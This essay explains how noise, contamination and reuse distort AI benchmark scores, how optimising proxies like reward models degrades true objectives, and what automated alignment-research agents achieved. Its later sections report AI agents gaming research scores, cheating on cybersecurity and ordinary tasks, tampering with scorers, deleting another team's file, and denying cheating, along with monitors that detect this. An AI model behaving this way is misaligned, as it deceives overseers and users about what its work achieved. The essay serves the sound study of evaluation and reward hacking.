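Scoring adds its own errors. Developers often use a language model to judge answers that have no single correct wording. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) points out that the usual error bars omit disagreement between judges and sensitivity to prompt wording. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), that work found typical standard errors 40% to 60% too small, so a reported standard error of 2 points would really be between 3.3 and 5 points. When a model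 is the judge, averaging over several judges reduces the variance more than any other single change.

### Comparing two models

If one model solves 350 of 500 problems and another solves 335, the first leads by 3 points. If the models were tested on different sets of 500 problems, the standard error of that difference would be 2.9 points. If they were tested on the same set, the problems that both solved or both failed cancel out. For example, if the first model alone solved 60 problems and the second alone solved 45, the standard error falls to 2.0 points. This problem-by-problem method, known as paired comparison, requires no extra testing, but the 3-point lead in this example could still be due to chance.

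Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than a hundred thousand pairs of models and found that the standard error of a paired difference is usually about the same as the standard error of a single model's score. When models score around 70% on 500 questions, a lead of less than 4 points is therefore weak evidence that the leading model is better.

Wang splits the remaining noise into two parts. Prediction noise arises because a model may answer the same question differently each time, and data noise arises because the test contains only a sample of the possible questions. Averaging several answers to each question reduces only the prediction noise, but this is usually the larger part when the two models are similar. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, a typical model needs a lead of 11 points to pass the conventional threshold for significance without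 pairing. Pairing lowers this to 8 points, and pairing with averaging lowers it to between 2 and 4.

Running the same test repeatedly doesn't reveal data noise, which comes from the choice of questions. Wang notes that one success can be enough evidence of ability if the task is an important open problem, because nobody solves one by guessing. However, failing such a problem shows almost nothing about a model's ability, so tests made only of very hard tasks are uninformative until models start to succeed.

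Developers also need to know which benchmarks give reliable guidance. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) examined the common shortcut of comparing datasets on small models and assuming that the better one will also be better for a large model. They defined a benchmark's signal as the gap between the highest and lowest scores in a group of models, divided by the average score. Its noise is the variation in one model's score over the last few saved versions of a training run, also divided by the average. The ratio of signal to noise had a correlation of 0.79 with how often small models correctly ranked pairs of datasets for a billion-parameter model, while neither quantity alone predicted this.

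To improve the ratio, they recommend averaging scores over several saved versions of a model, dropping noisy subtasks, and replacing the share of correct answers with a continuous measure of the probability the model assigns to the correct text. These changes help a benchmark predict its own later results, but a benchmark that reliably measured the wrong ability would predict its own results just as well.

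### Using the same test again and again

Error bars on a benchmark score are valid only if nobody has used the test to build the model. Every score reveals a little about the answers, and someone who collects enough scores can use them to raise a model's score.

Suppose a test has 500 yes-or-no questions with secret answers, and a contestant submits sheets of random guesses. The sheets score 50% on average, with a standard deviation of 2.2 points. The contestant then reverses every answer on each sheet that scored below half, which raises the average score to 51.8%. A majority vote of 100 of these sheets scores about 64%, and a vote of 400 scores about 76%. On new questions, the contestant would still average 50%. Honest developers gain information about a test's answers in the same way, though more slowly, whenever they try many settings and keep the ones that score best.

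Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, designed a leaderboard for machine-learning competitions that limits this leak. If a submission beats the contestant's best score so far by more than a fixed margin, the leaderboard shows the new score, rounded to a multiple of that margin. Otherwise it shows the old best score. With a margin of 3 points, a contestant whose best random sheet scored 54% would see a new number only after a sheet scored above 57%, which about one random sheet in a thousand does.

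The Ladder works because the displayed score can change only about 33 times as it rises from 0% to 100%, however many submissions the contestant makes. This allows few possible sequences of feedback, so the contestant can't learn much about the answers. On an ordinary leaderboard, the possible error grows with the square root of the number of submissions, k. Blum and Hardt prove that the Ladder's error is at most proportional to (log(kn)/n)^(1/3), where n is the number of test questions. In *Climbing a shaky ladder*, Hardt (2017) added randomness and improved the dependence on n from 1/n^(1/3) to 1/n^0.4. With this improvement, cutting the error tenfold takes about 300 times as many questions instead of 1,000 times as many.

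The Ladder doesn't give every submission an accurate score. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) states the Ladder's assumption that researchers care only about whether they have beaten the previous best. Blum and Hardt also applied the Ladder to real submissions from a Kaggle competition and got almost the same ranking as the ordinary leaderboard, but that competition had little overfitting to begin with.

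### Rebuilding two famous tests

Most academic benchmarks have no such protection, because their makers publish the test and anyone can use it without limit. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) checked how much this had damaged CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two sets of labelled photographs that had guided image recognition research for almost ten years. They collected new images from the original sources, followed the original labelling instructions, and tested a decade of models on 2,000 new images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet.

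| Test | Model | Original images | New images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Random features, an older method | 85.6% | 73.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | Best model | 98.4% | 95.5% |
| ImageNet | AlexNet, an early neural network | 56.5% | 44.0% |
| ImageNet | Best model on the original images | 82.9% | 72.2% |

Every model scored lower on the new images, by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet, but the order of the models hardly changed. Later models tended to drop less, even though researchers had developed them after more years of tuning on the same original images. If repeated tuning had caused the drops, these models should have dropped the most. For CIFAR-10, the new score was about 1.69 times the original score minus 72.7 points, so a model that improved from 90% to 95% on the original images improved by about 8.5 points on the new ones. For ImageNet, the multiplier was 1.11.

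Recht and colleagues think the new images were slightly harder, and they got almost the original ImageNet scores when they used only the easiest of their candidate images. This explanation is more convincing than overfitting because the gains carried over in full. The contestant with random sheets could improve only by learning the answers, whereas the ImageNet researchers were changing the design and training of their models, and a change that helps with thousands of photographs probably helps with others. In the school district that Koretz and colleagues studied, by contrast, the rise in scores on one test did not carry over to another.

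### The case for rankings

Moritz Hardt, who designed the Ladder with Blum, believes benchmarks are broken but fixable, according to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026). In *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, an essay previewing his new book, Hardt argues that benchmarks supply rankings of models, not measurements of them. Accuracy figures don't carry over even between similar datasets, but the order of models on CIFAR-10 largely agrees with the order on ImageNet, which agrees with the order on many other datasets. Researchers built another dataset, ImageNot, from noisy web data, choosing images as unlike ImageNet's as possible. When they retrained the main models of the ImageNet era on it from scratch, the ranking was the same.

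A proxy that ranks candidates in the same order as the target is enough for any method that uses only that order. But Hardt sees two reasons why rankings of language models are less dependable.

First, some language models are better prepared for the test than others, because the web text they trained on included more material resembling it. A weaker model can therefore rank above a stronger one. Hardt's remedy is to train every model on the same task-specific data just before the test, so that all are equally prepared.

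Second, benchmarks for language models often combine many tasks into one ranking. Suppose model A beats model B at coding and mathematics, and B beats A at translation. Ranking by average place puts A first, with 1.33 against 1.67. Now add two models that are worse than both at coding and mathematics but fall between them at translation. A's places are now first, first and fourth, averaging 2, while B's are still second, second and first, averaging 1.67. B takes the lead, although neither A nor B has changed. Hardt argues that greater diversity of tasks necessarily makes a combined ranking more sensitive to irrelevant changes like this. This is a problem for measuring general ability, which requires diverse tasks.

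### Whether the score rises with the ability

A stable ranking can still order models by something other than general ability. Psychologists say a test has construct validity when it measures what it is meant to measure.

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed how the makers of language-model benchmarks deal with it. They started with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences, found 2,189 that mentioned benchmarks and language models, and used a language model to narrow these to 522. A team of 29 experts then selected 445 articles that introduced a benchmark and answered 21 questions about each. Their main counts were:

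- 78.2% defined the ability that the benchmark was supposed to measure, but almost half of those definitions were contested;
- fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks;
- 53.4% presented evidence that the benchmark was valid;
- 16.0% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models.

The counts show what the articles reported, so a benchmark whose article gave no evidence of validity may still be valid. Some of the questions required judgement, and two experts reviewing the same article agreed only moderately. The review also left out benchmarks that companies released without publishing at these conferences.

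One of its examples shows how a test can fail to measure what it is meant to, even when nobody cheats. The American mathematics exam AIME forbids calculators, so its writers choose numbers that make the arithmetic easy. A model's AIME score therefore doesn't predict how well it will handle large numbers, which are harder for language models.

Contamination, a different fault, occurs when test questions, or close copies of them, appear in a model's training data, so the model can score well through memorisation. GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems that Bean and colleagues consider generally valid, yet models score significantly lower on newly written questions of the same kind. Bean and colleagues think contamination is the likely cause. Scores could also fall because the new questions are harder, as with the image tests, so it is more informative to check whether models that gained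 more on the old questions also gained more on the new ones.

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real programming tasks, and a solution counts as correct if it passes the tests attached to the task. Epoch AI reports in *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) that OpenAI said in February 2026 that the benchmark had lost its value. Models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the tests OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions.

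Together, these faults can reverse a ranking. Suppose 50 of the 500 tasks have tests that accept only the original programmer's solution. A model that has memorised nothing and solves 80% of the other 450 tasks scores 360 out of 500, or 72%. A weaker model that solves 76% of those 450 but has memorised the accepted answers to 40 of the faulty tasks scores 382, or 76.4%.

### What a point is worth

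Critics of benchmark charts object that the units are arbitrary even when the test is sound. A score is usually the share of tasks completed, so the size of a gain depends on which tasks the test includes.

Suppose tasks come in four levels of difficulty and models master one more level each year. The first benchmark below has 10, 10, 60 and 20 tasks at the four levels, and the second has 40, 30, 20 and 10.

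| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First benchmark | 10% | 20% | 80% | 100% |
| Second benchmark | 40% | 70% | 90% | 100% |

Progress seems to accelerate sharply in the third year on the first benchmark, but to slow steadily on the second. Both benchmarks rank the four years' models in the same order, and on this evidence only that order is meaningful. A claim that progress has accelerated, or that models are halfway to human ability, needs a scale with independent meaning, such as the money an AI system earns or the time skilled people need for the tasks it can complete.

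A benchmark's ranking of models is only reliable, though, when better models can do everything that worse ones can. If one model solves 50% of easier problems and 30% of hard ones, and another solves 70% and 10%, the second leads by 58% to 46% on a test with 80 easier problems and 20 hard ones. On a test with 20 easier problems and 80 hard ones, the first leads by 34% to 22%. To say which model is more able in general, someone has to decide how much each kind of problem matters.

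### Loops that improve against a test

These weaknesses matter more when a system uses a test to improve itself. Typically, an AI agent edits its own code, takes a test and keeps the version that scores higher. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026) identified 114 studies that ran such a loop, evaluated it and claimed an improvement.

Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues argue that an agent of this kind can get only as good as the test that scores it. Once every candidate gets nearly full marks, the scores no longer show which edits help. Long searches against a fixed evaluator stalled in this way in their experiments. Strictly, the test limits only what the loop can select for. An edit that raises the score may also improve skills the test doesn't cover, but nothing in the loop would protect those skills from later edits.

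The quality of the evaluator also matters well before scores reach their maximum. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, surveyed 1,250 papers and ranked evaluators from most to least reliable: proof checkers, running code against tests, trained or prompted AI judges, and a model's confidence in its own answers. Systems with more reliable evaluators had generally shown stronger self-improvement, although the survey describes this as a qualitative pattern, not a measured law. The pattern may partly reflect what researchers choose to study. Of the 45 self-improving systems in the *MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) census, 31 improved against a target that a machine could check, such as a test suite or an answer key.

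Chen and colleagues conclude that loops tend to degrade without external grounding, meaning information from outside the loop. In one study they describe, models from three companies criticised and revised their own answers for ten rounds. The amount of new information in each revision fell by 55%, but a single outside check in the third round raised it again. This measures how much the answers changed, not whether they improved. Real systems can mix in outside information, but the survey found that nobody has established how little is enough.

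Another system in the survey, A-Evolve-Training, ran four rounds of further training on a 30-billion-parameter model over several weeks, with no person involved. At one point, new candidates were setting records on the system's internal metric without improving on an external target. The system detected this and began to treat a high internal score as evidence against a candidate. Without the external target, it would have had no sign that the internal metric had failed. The system finished with 0.86 on a public leaderboard, where the best human entry had 0.87.

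Iacob and colleagues tried to raise the limit on performance by improving the evaluator along with the agent. Their system, the Red Queen Gödel Machine, keeps its AI evaluators fixed for a period and then tests possible replacements. It adopts a new evaluator only if, by a cautious estimate, the new one is more accurate on a fixed set of real examples with known answers. It then discards the old evaluator's scores because they aren't comparable with the new one's.

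The results were mixed. In coding, the system reached a higher pass rate than the best earlier method while using 1.35 to 1.72 times fewer tokens. For writing research papers, a panel of four AI reviewers accepted 38.8% of its papers on average, against 21.8% for a system with a fixed evaluator. One of those reviewers came from the new system itself, but without it the figures are 42.0% and 25.7%. For mathematical proofs, the best version averaged 4.33 points out of 7, compared with 4.07 for a hand-built system, but produced fewer completely correct proofs. The paper-writing result is the least reliable, because AI reviewers may share tastes that have little to do with good research. Iacob and colleagues acknowledge that their evaluator is limited to what its fixed examples can measure.

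### Whether many tests reveal one ability

One reply is that no single test has to measure general ability. If a system improves on many different tests, the simplest explanation may be that something all the tests depend on has improved.

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) sets out the statistical version of this idea. In a latent factor model, each score is the sum of an unobserved shared ability, a part specific to that test, and random error. Tests of the same ability should agree with each other, and they should agree less with tests of other abilities. Without the second requirement, any agreement between tests would count as evidence.

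Suppose each test has a correlation of 0.6 with general ability, and the rest of each score is independent of the other tests. The average of ten tests then has a correlation of 0.92 with the ability, so averaging seems to work well. Now suppose a fifth of the variance in every score comes from something else the tests share, such as how much each model has practised the format of benchmark questions. The average's correlation with the ability falls to 0.77, and it can't exceed 0.80 however many tests we add. Yet the correlation between any two tests rises from 0.36 to 0.56. Tests can therefore agree more even when their scores are weaker evidence of a shared ability.

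Tests that nobody had optimised for can help distinguish ability from practice. If a model gains 10 points on familiar benchmarks and 8 on an equally difficult one written after its training, most of the gain probably reflects ability. If it gains only 1 point on the new test, most of the gain probably came from practice. The image models' gains carried over in full to newly collected images, and their ranking held after retraining on deliberately different data. This is good evidence of a shared ability to classify images, but not of general ability.

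For language models, the evidence is less clear. The lower scores on new school mathematics problems suggest that part of the earlier scores came from memory. New tests can also rank models differently, as Iacob and colleagues point out for two coding benchmarks introduced in 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did better on DeepSWE, which rewrites tasks so that models can't have memorised them, while Anthropic's Claude did better on FrontierCode, which tests whether the code is good enough to merge into a project. The two models were nearly tied on the standard coding benchmarks, so these results are consistent with a shared coding ability. They suggest that when two models are close in that ability, their order depends on which other qualities a test rewards.

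## Experiments that optimise a proxy and track a better measure

Developers who doubt a rising benchmark score can look for a new test that nobody has optimised. Experimenters can plan such a check from the start. They choose two measures of the same thing, a proxy that is easy to obtain and a better reference measure that is harder to obtain. They optimise only the proxy and use the reference measure in place of the target. They then plot both against optimisation pressure to see how far the search can push the proxy before the reference measure stops rising.

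Suppose a school chooses its textbooks and timetable by their effect on a short multiple-choice test. Each term, outside examiners also give some pupils an hour-long oral exam, but they keep the results from the staff until the end of the year. If the test average goes from 62 to 66, 69 and then 71, while the oral average goes from 50 to 53, 54 and then 51, the last term's changes were probably a mistake, but the staff couldn't have known that at the time.

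AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of simple tasks that DeepMind released in 2017, uses this design. The agent receives a visible reward while a hidden score records whether it did what the designers wanted. The robot that stood in a sprinkler to make its tomatoes look watered comes from this set. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, rewrote the tasks as text and found that both leading and mid-sized language models gamed the visible reward.

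### How much pressure best-of-n applies

In 2022, OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* set out the mathematics of the simplest search, best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers from a language model and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. OpenAI measures the amount of optimisation by the KL divergence between the new distribution of answers and the original one:

KL = Σ p_new(x) log(p_new(x) / p_old(x))

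The sum runs over all possible answers. It is zero if no probability has changed, and is measured in nats if the logarithms are natural. For example, if someone accepts only answers from a set that the model produces 1% of the time, each accepted answer becomes 100 times as likely as before, and the divergence is log 100, or 4.6 nats.

To find the divergence for best-of-n, let q be the fraction of the model's answers that score lower than a given answer. For a single random answer, q is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The best of n answers falls below q only if all n do, which has probability qⁿ, so its probability density is nqⁿ⁻¹. The divergence is the average of log(nqⁿ⁻¹) over the winning answers. This equals log n plus (n − 1) times the average of log q, which is −1/n, so

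KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

For n = 100 this is 4.605 − 0.99 = 3.62 nats. That is about one nat less than the figure for accepting only the top 1% of answers, because the best of 100 sometimes falls outside the top 1%.

| Answers drawn | KL divergence in nats |
|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 |
| 64 | 3.17 |
| 100 | 3.62 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 |

Each tenfold increase in n adds only about 2.3 nats, so best-of-n can't optimise the proxy very far with a reasonable amount of compute. In OpenAI's experiments on tasks such as summarisation, reinforcement learning typically reached about 10 nats before the true objective began to fall. Best-of-n would need about 60,000 answers per question to reach 10 nats.

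Best-of-n makes up for this by being easy to study. One batch of answers is enough to estimate the reference measure for every n up to the batch size, by averaging over all subsets of size n. Suppose four answers, ordered from the lowest proxy score to the highest, have true values of 2, 5, 9 and 6. Best-of-2 picks the top answer from three of the six possible pairs, the next from two and the third from one, so its average true value is (3 × 6 + 2 × 9 + 1 × 5)/6 = 6.83. The averages for n from 1 to 4 are 5.5, 6.83, 6.75 and 6. The average proxy score of the selected answer rises with n, but the average true value peaks at n = 2.

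The method can also compete with more elaborate ones. For WebGPT, a model that answers questions by browsing the web, best-of-64 did better than OpenAI's reinforcement-learning model. OpenAI thinks this may be partly because drawing 64 answers let the model visit many more websites.

### Curves for reward models

Measuring the true objective is expensive when it requires human judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human judges with a "gold-standard" reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the true objective. They used it to label pairs of answers, then trained smaller proxy reward models on those labels. They optimised a language model against each proxy, using best-of-n or reinforcement learning, and recorded the gold score throughout.

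They expressed distance from the original model as d, the square root of the KL divergence, and found that two formulas fit the gain in gold score:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

In each formula, α determines how fast the gold score rises at first, and β determines how much overoptimisation lowers it. Both values differ between the two methods.

The formula for best-of-n is a parabola that peaks at d = α/(2β) with a gain of α²/(4β). With α = 1 and β = 0.2, best-of-100 gains 1.18 and best-of-1,400 reaches the peak of 1.25. Best-of-60,000 gains 1.16, slightly less than best-of-100, despite using 600 times as many answers.

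For reinforcement learning, the gold score peaks at log d = α/β − 1 and then declines more gradually than for best-of-n. If both methods peaked at 10 nats, the gold score would, by these formulas, return to its starting level at 40 nats for best-of-n and about 74 for reinforcement learning. The reinforcement-learning formula can't be right near d = 0, though, because its slope becomes infinite there.

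With larger proxy reward models, the gold score peaked higher and after more optimisation. The coefficients changed smoothly with the number of parameters, so developers could in principle predict how much a bigger reward model would help. If β fell by half in the best-of-n example, the peak would move from 6.25 to 25 nats and the maximum gain would double. More training data also raised the gold score and reduced overoptimisation, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were little better than chance. A larger language model gained less from the same proxy, but its gold score peaked at about the same distance.

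Reinforcement learning required a much larger KL divergence from the original model than best-of-n to achieve the same gain. When Gao and colleagues compared the methods at equal proxy scores instead of equal KL divergence, the gold scores were similar. KL divergence is therefore a poor way to compare optimisation pressure across methods, as OpenAI also warned. Adding a KL penalty to reinforcement learning did not measurably improve the gold score at a given KL divergence, so in these experiments the penalty worked much like stopping early.

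### Corrections and repeated retraining

*Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) later proved that the best-of-n formula, log n − (n − 1)/n, is only an upper bound on the divergence. The derivation assumes that no two draws tie, but a language model can give the same answer twice. Suppose a model has only two possible answers, each with probability one half. Best-of-100 almost always returns the better one, which roughly doubles its probability, so the divergence is about log 2, or 0.69 nats, instead of the 3.62 given by the formula. The formula is a good approximation for long answers that rarely repeat, but for short ones it can greatly overstate how aggressive the search is.

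Gao and colleagues trained each proxy once and then left it fixed. Developers can instead collect new judgements on the optimised model's answers, retrain the reward model and continue. This should help, because the new answers include the ones that the old reward model overrated. Lorenz Wolf, Robert Kirk and Mirco Musolesi tested this approach in 2025 with simulated human preferences. Overoptimisation tended to decrease from round to round as the reward models came closer to the preferences they were meant to predict, but the gains also shrank. Restarting each round from the original language model was the most reliable approach, though it limited how far the model could improve. Models that continued from an overoptimised version often failed to recover.

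Each round of retraining draws on fresh judgements from the reference measure, so these results apply only where someone can keep supplying such judgements.

### AI agents that research supervision

In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues at Anthropic and its fellowship programme applied the design to research itself. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, they gave AI agents the open alignment problem of how to train a strong model when the only available teacher is a weaker one. This problem is a stand-in for people supervising AI systems more capable than they are.

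The agents' score was the "performance gap recovered", or PGR. Researchers measure the accuracy of the weak teacher and that of the strong model when it learns from correct labels. Then

PGR = (accuracy of the new method − accuracy of the teacher) / (accuracy with correct labels − accuracy of the teacher)

A PGR of 0 means that the strong model does no better than its weak teacher, and a PGR of 1 means that it does as well as it would if trained on correct labels. If the teacher is right 60% of the time and correct labels would bring the strong model to 80%, a method that reaches 75% has a PGR of 0.75.

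The teacher had 0.5 billion parameters and the student had 4 billion. Their task was to judge which of two chat answers people preferred. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel, sharing findings and code, and reached 0.97 in five days (800 cumulative agent-hours). Computing and model use cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

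Since the agents didn't have the correct labels, some of their methods optimised proxies of their own. One used evolution strategies to train the student to give confident answers that didn't change when the two chat answers swapped places, and had a PGR of 0.93. Measuring consistency requires no labels, and here it was a good guide to accuracy, although a model can be consistently wrong.

The 0.97 figure is a proxy score, however. The agents could submit predictions to a scoring server as often as they liked, so they were optimising against the test data. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this in effect made their test set a validation set, used for choosing between methods. Better evidence comes from tasks that the agents had not used to develop their methods. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method had a PGR of 0.94 at checking mathematics and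 0.47 at checking code, which was still double the human baseline. Another leading method reached 0.75 on mathematics but lowered performance on code. The researchers adjusted the methods' settings for the new tasks but not the methods themselves.

They also tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. The method had a PGR of 0.78 on the original chat data, but it improved the larger model's held-out score by only half a point, which was within random error. Wen and colleagues suspect that the cause was their simple way of extracting the larger model's preferences, and a single trial can't rule that out. They also conclude that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular data and models they were developed on.

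### Attempts to game the research score

Some agents tried to raise the PGR without finding a better way to supervise a model. On the mathematics task, one noticed that the most common answer to each problem was usually right and ignored the teacher. On the coding task, agents ran the programs they were supposed to judge. Others tried many random starting points and kept the one that happened to score highest, or worked out some of the hidden labels from changes in the score.

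None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and the agents found new ones after the researchers patched the environment. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was very strict, around ten across hundreds of hours of work. Anthropic reports that the researchers detected and disqualified these entries.

The researchers prepared a second set of test data for each task, different from the training data, to expose methods that relied on shortcuts. On mathematics and coding, methods that exploited patterns in the data also did well on this second set. The second mathematics set came from a different competition, but the most common answer to a problem can be a good guess in any competition. A reference measure can expose a shortcut only if the shortcut fails on that measure. Wen and colleagues therefore recommend developing methods on several kinds of task and testing them on entirely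 new datasets.

### Reducing ten alignment failures

In a larger study from August 2026, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner set agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. Teams of five agents worked on one behaviour at a time for up to 48 hours. Each method they proposed got about 30 minutes of training on one processor, and the agents could not copy behaviour from a stronger model.

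For each failure, the agents optimised scores on three to five benchmarks. The study measures progress on a benchmark as the share of the gap to a perfect score that a method closes. For example, going from 50% to 80% closes 60% of the gap. The overall score is the geometric mean of these shares, which penalises uneven progress. A method that closes 80%, 80% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks has an ordinary average of 57% but a geometric mean of 40%. If a method makes no progress on one benchmark, its overall score is zero.

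Chen and colleagues report the following scores for the best methods:

| Failure | Share of the distance closed |
|---|---|
| Exploiting a proxy instead of doing what the user wants | 96% |
| Deception under pressure | 82% |
| Following instructions hidden in data | 79% |
| Complying with disguised harmful requests | 67% |
| Social bias | 60% |
| Violating privacy | 57% |
| Seeking power | 41% |
| Making claims that a source doesn't support | 40% |
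| Concealing uncertainty | 39% |
| Agreeing with a user's false belief | 26% |

Each failure also had a held-out benchmark that the agents never saw, because the operating system blocked their access to it. For all ten failures, the method that scored highest on the optimised benchmarks also beat the untrained model on the held-out one. This check was more demanding for some failures than for others. For hidden instructions, the held-out benchmark tested an agent using tools instead of text processing, while for power seeking it used different games from the same collection.

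The researchers then chose among the leading methods by their held-out scores, so they needed another reference measure. They used Petri, an automated audit in which one AI system invents scenarios meant to provoke the bad behaviour and an AI judge rates the worst response. The chosen methods did better than the untrained models for almost every failure and length of conversation. They also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.

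Two further experiments in the study show how these gains depend on the score. In the first, the agents optimised only one benchmark, and the result did not generalise. In the second, the researchers allowed only methods that an AI judge considered sufficiently novel. For agreement with false beliefs, this search produced a method that scored higher on the optimised benchmarks than the ordinary one, but the resulting model did worse in the audit, where it was only slightly better than the untrained model. For power seeking, the novel method scored about the same as the ordinary one on the benchmarks and did far better in the audit. So the benchmark score did not reliably predict which of two good methods would look safer in an open-ended conversation.

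Twenty-eight safety researchers also proposed methods for seven of the failures, with up to eight hours for each idea. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven. But Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts and so benefited from selection.

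### What the improvements cost

Chen and colleagues rejected any method that significantly reduced general ability, as measured by 300 academic knowledge questions, 200 mathematics problems and 200 tests of following precise instructions. They describe the chosen methods as largely preserving capability. Knowledge scores were unchanged or higher in eight of the ten cases, and mathematics scores in seven, though one mathematics score fell by 10 points. Instruction-following scores fell in all ten cases, and in five of them by 9.5 to 12 points.

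These methods passed the check because a method failed only if the trained model's 95% confidence interval lay entirely below the original model's. With so few questions, the score had to drop by roughly 11 to 13 points for a method to fail. The authors say that the check can rule out a collapse but not a smaller loss.

Ten falls out of ten are unlikely to be luck. If falls and rises were equally likely and independent, the chance of ten falls would be 1 in 1,024. The ten cases involve only five starting models, and an unusually high starting measurement could affect every case that shares it. But even if results for the same model always moved together, the chance would be 1 in 32.

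A paired comparison would have been more sensitive, since both versions of a model faced the same 200 instructions. Suppose training made a model fail 30 instructions that it used to follow and follow 10 that it used to fail. Its score would fall by 10 percentage points, with a standard error of about 3. That is strong evidence of a real loss, but the study's check could miss it. Agents searching for the highest safety score may tend towards losses of this size because the score doesn't penalise them.

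The study also includes an experiment closer to how a developer might use such agents. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model, and tested over 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best solution used only about 2,400 training examples and reached an alignment score of 65% in the Petri audit, compared with 72% for the released model, which had been through Anthropic's full alignment training. The 65% is weaker evidence, however, because the agent was optimising the Petri score as its proxy, whereas the main experiments had used the audit as a reference measure.

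### How often models exploit the gap

An experimenter can also count how often a model gets a good score by means that its designers didn't intend. In Chen and colleagues' study, a monitor read the record of each attempt, including the agent's written reasoning, and flagged 39 of 1,601 methods, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score. Only one flagged method, a lucky repeat, reached the top three for its failure, and the researchers reported none of them as a best method. The 2.4% covers only what the monitor recognised, and Chen and colleagues note that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

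Reading a model's reasoning is useful for detecting reward hacking because the reasoning often describes what the model is doing. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) cites a finding by Thaman that 72% of reward-hacking episodes included an explicit rationale in the reasoning. A monitor would have to identify the other 28% from the model's actions alone.

*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) found much higher rates of cheating. It tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks and examined each attempt individually. The average pass rate was 41.5%, but the models solved only 26.1% of the tasks without cheating, so 37% of the passes were not genuine. Cheating raised some models' scores as much as fivefold. Explicitly prohibiting it and warning that it meant automatic failure reduced the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, but four models cheated more when told not to.

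The UK's AI Security Institute also used cybersecurity tasks. All five models it tested tried to cheat, with GPT-5.4 doing so at a rate of 14.1% (The Decoder, *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*). Most of them would not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*).

The newest figures, from December 2026, are lower for some developers. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives, for 20 models, the share of runs in which agents cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), an agent cheats if it tampers with the scorer, reaches a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, or crosses a boundary. In one case, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using.

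GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least often, in 0.8% of runs, and the seven models with the lowest rates were all from OpenAI and Anthropic. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs and its Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports rates of 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

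These differences are too large to be mainly random error, but they don't show that cheating has fallen from 14% to below 1% in a few months, because the UK institute and Gray Swan used different tasks and definitions. A model's cheating rate can also change with its surroundings. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, Vaid (2026) tested six leading models and told the agents that work passing the visible tests would count as accepted. A third of them cheated in the first round, before they had seen anyone else's work. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted.

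The cheating rate is itself a proxy for whether a model does what its users intend. A developer could lower it by training the model to work honestly, or by training away only the kinds of cheating that Gray Swan tests for. Gray Swan makes the second approach harder by keeping its test items private, but developers could still learn what sort of behaviour the test covers.

### Errors that the reference measure shares

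All of these experiments need a reference measure that somebody can take. If that measure shares some of the proxy's errors, the experiment will understate the damage from optimising the proxy.

Suppose the reference measure equals the target plus an error, and the proxy equals the reference measure plus another error. Let the target and both errors be independent and normally distributed, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Among 100 candidates, the one with the highest proxy score will have, on average, a proxy score of 4.35, a reference score of 2.90 and a true value of 1.45. The experimenters will see that the proxy overstated the reference measure by 1.45, but not that the reference measure overstated the target by the same amount.

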